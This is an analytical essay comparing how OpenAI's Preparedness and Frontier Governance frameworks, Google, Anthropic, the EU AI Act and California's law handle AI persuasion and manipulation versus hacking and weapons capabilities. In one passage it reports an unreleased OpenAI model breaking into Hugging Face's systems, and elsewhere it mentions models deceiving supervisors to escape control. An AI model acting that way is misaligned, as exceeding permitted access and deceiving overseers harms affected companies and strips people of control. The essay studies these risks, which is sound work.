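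OpenAI tests the model on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory, because it can't let novices try to make one with the model's help. A score above a preset line is only a warning. Experts may then run slower tests, and a group of company leaders recommends whether to treat the threshold as crossed. If a model is rated High in biology, OpenAI has to protect it from theft and build strong safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. If it is rated Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

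OpenAI has used a Critical threshold at least once. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. That possibility was enough to trigger a response. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring all of Astra's tool use and paused much of its training and testing until it could move them to more secure systems. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests, and in *Path to Astra* it confirmed that the model was Critical.

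Besides the threshold, a recent breach gave reason for caution. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. A threshold is of little use when nobody suspects that a model is near it. Still, Astra shows that a company will sometimes accept large costs and delays because a model is too good at solving a certain kind of problem, while no company seems to have done so because a model was too persuasive.

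### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI once had a rule for persuasion. The first version of its framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI (2023) gave each category four levels, and a model's highest rating after safeguards determined what the company could do with it.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI could do with it |
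|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | As persuasive as a typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Release it |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Neither |

The levels are based on how persuasive a model is, but the worry was mostly that a model could supply strong persuasion at almost no cost. Such persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a long conversation on a doorstep. OpenAI compared a model at the medium level to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

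OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, though only just, and the other three risks as low. GPT-4o's written arguments were no more persuasive than human ones overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. The rating had no practical effect because OpenAI could release models rated medium.

The step from medium to high was very large. Elite debaters are much more persuasive than a randomly chosen person, but few of them could change a country. The AI systems that beat such debaters in 2026 would therefore have fallen somewhere between the two levels, and OpenAI would have had to decide whether it could release them. It is hard to see what test would have settled this, because a conversation experiment measures only what someone can do by talking, and people who change countries usually also rely on an office, a movement or a television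 audience.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI never had to make that decision under the old rules, because it removed persuasion from the framework on 15 April 2025. It kept biological and chemical weapons and hacking, and added AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was only part of the company's safety work (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025).

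Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The harm must have a plausible way of happening, and tests must closely track the potential for it. The harm must also be severe, and AI must make something possible that was not possible before. The harm must either be felt immediately or be impossible to put right. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the criteria but did not say which ones it failed.

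Persuasion probably meets OpenAI's novelty criterion. Propaganda and fraud are old, but OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale or cost, and models that persuade people cheaply and without tiring seem to qualify. The severity criterion is harder to meet. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To cause 200 billion dollars of damage by fraud, a model would have to take 10,000 dollars from each of 20 million people. A manipulated election could easily be worse, but the harm has no agreed dollar value and may not include any deaths.

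Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks that only the last criterion could explain the decision. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepts that it is reasonable to leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But he objects that persuasion might not be that kind of harm, because persuaded people may no longer want to stop it. Members of a sect, for example, are often free to leave but stay because they believe in it. A model at the old Critical level could presumably also convince people that it wasn't at that level.

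Mowshowitz also disagrees with OpenAI's claim that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. He agrees about medium-level persuasion, such as cheap propaganda, but he doesn't think any response by society could cope with a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. He thinks a company should track such an ability long before it becomes dangerous.

Nobody has built anything like that, and most of the opinion changes researchers have measured faded within months. This is a reason to set the threshold high, but not to have none. OpenAI had no Critical models in April 2025, yet it kept the Critical level for the abilities it still tracked. It also created a second list of "research" categories for risks it couldn't yet measure or define well enough. It put nuclear weapons on this list, even though it accepts that nobody can fully study that risk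 without classified information. Persuasion would have fitted there too, and Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI left it off both lists seems right.

Fortune (2025) reported that other critics also objected to the removal of persuasion. It also reported a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models with extra training for a particular purpose. Those tests matter for influence too, because a modest amount of targeted training made a small open model about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

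### Influence over the company and influence over the public

OpenAI kept tracking some kinds of influence. The 2023 version counted deception and "social engineering" (tricking people into giving away access or secrets) as part of persuasion. The 2025 version puts social engineering in the research category for models that can carry out long plans without human direction, and deception in the one for models that might undermine their own safeguards.

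Both concern a model that could deceive people to carry out an attack or escape control. In OpenAI's framework, they have consequences only if the model is already High or Critical at something else, such as hacking. This fits the problem-solving definition, under which the dangerous ability is technical and deception mainly helps a model use it. The framework would not cover a model that was good only at changing the minds of voters or customers.

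### Harmful manipulation returns without levels

A year later, OpenAI again addressed influence over the public, this time in its Frontier Governance Framework. The company announced the framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework also remains in force.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks of hacking, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It defines three tiers for the other three risks. For example, a model is in the lowest tier for hacking if it is about as useful as public resources or helps with known methods of attack. It is in the highest tier if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of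 attack on a well-defended target.

OpenAI gives harmful manipulation one short paragraph and no tiers. It calls its approach exploratory and says it may change substantially. It also thinks monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing before release.

When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it sometimes treats the model as having crossed it, as it did with Astra. OpenAI can't apply this rule, its most cautious, to manipulation, because manipulation has no tiers and therefore no threshold.

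The document counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. A fraud that took 10,000 dollars from each of 100,000 people would reach the lower threshold, but only if all those conversations counted as one incident. The single-incident condition could therefore exclude a good deal of harm from influence, which tends to consist of many small losses.

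In August 2026 OpenAI promised further changes to the Preparedness Framework, but the reasons it gave concerned hacking, monitoring and keeping models contained. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, lists what OpenAI looks for among users after release: hacking, biological weapons, attempts to copy its models, and misbehaviour by the models themselves. The list omits manipulation, but this proves little, since OpenAI has long published separate reports on the influence operations it disrupts. Still, if monitoring is to replace a threshold, it would help to know what the company monitors for and what would make it act.

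### Google's exploratory level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the first level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google marks the level as exploratory and warns that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

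Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its capability levels so that a model doesn't reach a level unnoticed between tests. For example, if a level corresponded to a score of 80 and models typically gained 10 points between full assessments, an alert at 70 would give Google time to prepare. Before releasing a model that has reached a level to the public, Google has to write a safety case (a structured argument that the release would be safe enough) and get it approved.

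It also has to protect the model from thieves, who could remove the safeguards. For manipulation, Google recommends security level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-funded criminals but not the most capable governments. Google argues that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society has workable defences against it, so very costly security would not be worth the loss of innovation. It recommends the same level for weapons and hacking, for different reasons, so the level doesn't by itself suggest that Google takes manipulation less seriously than weapons. It recommends stronger security only for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research.

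In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation level. DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro show how hard it is to judge whether a model has reached it. Gemini changed many people's minds about an imaginary investment, which is some evidence that it meets the first half of the definition, though it had less effect on what they did with real money. An experiment with small bonuses and fictitious products cannot test the second half, which is about severe harm, so somebody has to estimate what would happen if criminals or governments used the model on millions of people.

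Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which somebody uses the model to harm others. This leaves out a chatbot that makes its users dependent without anyone intending it. Google also has no lower capability level for manipulation like the one it tracks for weapons, at which the harm could be significant but not severe.

Finally, Google may take into account what other companies' models can already do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's own release adds less risk. OpenAI has a similar rule but requires its own safeguards to stay better than the rival's. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but it could eventually excuse every company's release. Several companies already have models that persuade people well, so each could truthfully say that its own adds little risk.

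### Anthropic, Europe and California

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, since revised, set thresholds for weapons and AI research but not for persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged in a note that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but wrote that it didn't yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. This explanation is more candid than OpenAI's but similar in substance.

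The European Union gives manipulation more weight. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 offers them a way to comply. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI took its list of four from the Code. The Code's definition of manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers. Decision-makers matter because a persuasive AI might need to win over only a few people if one of them ran an AI company.

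The Code also expects companies to define measurable tiers for each of the four risks. OpenAI's public document only summarizes its full framework, so the company may have unpublished tiers for manipulation. They probably aren't very precise, though, because OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk.

A separate part of the AI Act bans AI systems that use deceptive or purposely manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban applies regardless of how capable the system is, so it could cover cases that a capability threshold would miss. But someone would have to show that the technique caused the harm, which has been very hard to do with chatbots.

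California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them set their own thresholds. The law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, escaped its developer's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law doesn't mention manipulation as a catastrophic risk, but theft includes theft by false pretences, so it covers a persuasive AI that defrauds people on its own initiative, though not one that helps a person commit fraud or changes the result of an election.

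### Are the companies' reasons good enough?

The companies treat manipulation more lightly for four main reasons: the harm is slower, society can defend itself, tests before release are poor, and monitoring after release works better.

The claim that the harm is slower has some support, since the opinion changes measured so far mostly faded. But people can act before the effect fades. A voter persuaded in the last week of a campaign may cast her vote before she changes her mind back, and a pensioner who transfers his savings to a stranger may never recover them. The claim therefore applies better to the gradual spread of an ideology than to fraud.

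Banks can delay suspicious payments, newspapers can expose fake campaigns, and in one experiment a warning helped people resist an AI's political arguments. But these defences were mostly built for human persuaders, and they depend on somebody noticing the manipulation. Mowshowitz's objection applies here too, because a defence that relies on people's judgement weakens as the persuader gets better at influencing that judgement.

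The complaint about tests is partly about cost. OpenAI now releases models so often that it wants automated tests it can repeat for each one. Studies like DeepMind's need thousands of people, and AI listeners are a much cheaper but unreliable substitute.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows what score on a persuasion test would indicate a risk of severe harm. The biology tests are also indirect, so OpenAI has to judge how well they predict what a novice could do in a real laboratory. Its judgement is probably better in biology, because it knows more about what makes a pathogen deadly than about what makes a speaker dangerous. But the company could still use a rough persuasion threshold to decide when to investigate further.

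Monitoring after release is the best of the four arguments, at least for organised propaganda. The damage a network of fake accounts can do depends on how many accounts there are and how well they hide, and a mediocre model could write the posts. A test of the model's persuasiveness would miss most of this, while a company that can see the accounts' activity may find the network. But a company can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, and some harms involve no malicious user, such as when a person becomes dependent on a chatbot.

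Rules about behaviour could help with that last problem. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the latest version of OpenAI's rules for its models much like the previous one in both philosophy and practice. These rules cover flattery, which a threshold for persuasive ability would probably miss. But rules also need tests, since OpenAI already had a rule against flattery when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, ten days after it dropped persuasion from the framework.

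### The talker and the solver under each set of rules

The differences are easier to see with two imaginary models, versions of the talker and the solver with more precisely defined abilities.

The talker convinces two thirds of the people it argues with on any political question, and persuades one in ten to hand over a large part of their savings. But it programs only about as well as an average professional, and knows no more about dangerous germs than a textbook contains.

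The solver can't persuade anyone of anything, but it can carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. It can also guide a person with basic training through making a known biological weapon.

The table shows what each would trigger, assuming that the developer tests it properly.

| Rules | The talker | The solver |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | High for persuasion: no release | Critical for hacking: no further development |
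| OpenAI, April 2025 | No threshold | Critical for hacking: halt development until safeguards are adequate |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | A named risk without tiers; mainly monitoring after release | Top tier for hacking, middle tier for weapons |
| Google, April 2026 | Manipulation level 1, if severe harm is likely: safety case and security level 2+ | Level 1 for hacking and weapons: safety case and security level 2+ |
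| Anthropic, May 2025 | No threshold | Weapons threshold: stronger security and safeguards against misuse |
| EU Code of Practice | Must assess and reduce the risk | Must assess and reduce the risk |
| California | Nothing, unless it commits a very large fraud without human oversight | Covered if a large enough disaster is foreseeable |

The problem-solving system triggers concern under every set of rules. OpenAI's first framework would have barred the release of the socially influential system, but sixteen months later that system would have crossed none of the company's thresholds. OpenAI could still refuse to release it, and the company's ban on political campaigning would still apply, but OpenAI would not have committed in advance to withholding it.

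Whether the talker meets Google's threshold depends on the word "severe". Someone at Google would have to predict that a model that can take the savings of one person in ten would cause harm on a very large scale. That prediction seems easy for this talker, but it would be much harder for a model that persuaded one person in a thousand, even though that would still be half a million people out of 500 million users.

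Giving each model a little of the other's ability would affect their results differently. If the solver learned to deceive its supervisors, OpenAI's 2025 rules would require safeguards that could withstand the deception. Becoming a slightly better programmer would change nothing for the talker until it reached the High threshold for hacking. A warm but unremarkable companion chatbot, of the kind people have become attached to, would not cross any capability threshold in the table.

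### AGI as a trigger in a contract

The agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 used artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself as a threshold. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm the claim. OpenAI would then stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, but it would keep its rights to models and products until 2032.

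This arrangement specified a capability level and a response to reaching it, but the companies announced no test for the panel to use. The solver might well fail the standard of economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter, because much paid work involves selling, managing, teaching or negotiating. If the panel used the AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, the solver could pass with full marks, because persuasion earns no points.

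In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that an earlier agreement between the two companies tied AGI to the ability to generate about 100 billion dollars in profit. A model could pass this test by making that money from inventing drugs or from persuading people to buy subscriptions they don't need. The test is close to the goal-achievement definition, with profit as the only goal.

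An independent panel made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. But independent experts disagree about what general intelligence is, so the choice of members could largely determine the result. The verdict would also have been a poor guide to danger, since it was mainly meant to settle who got paid and who could use which research. Both the solver and the talker would need strict safeguards whether or not the panel called them AGIs.
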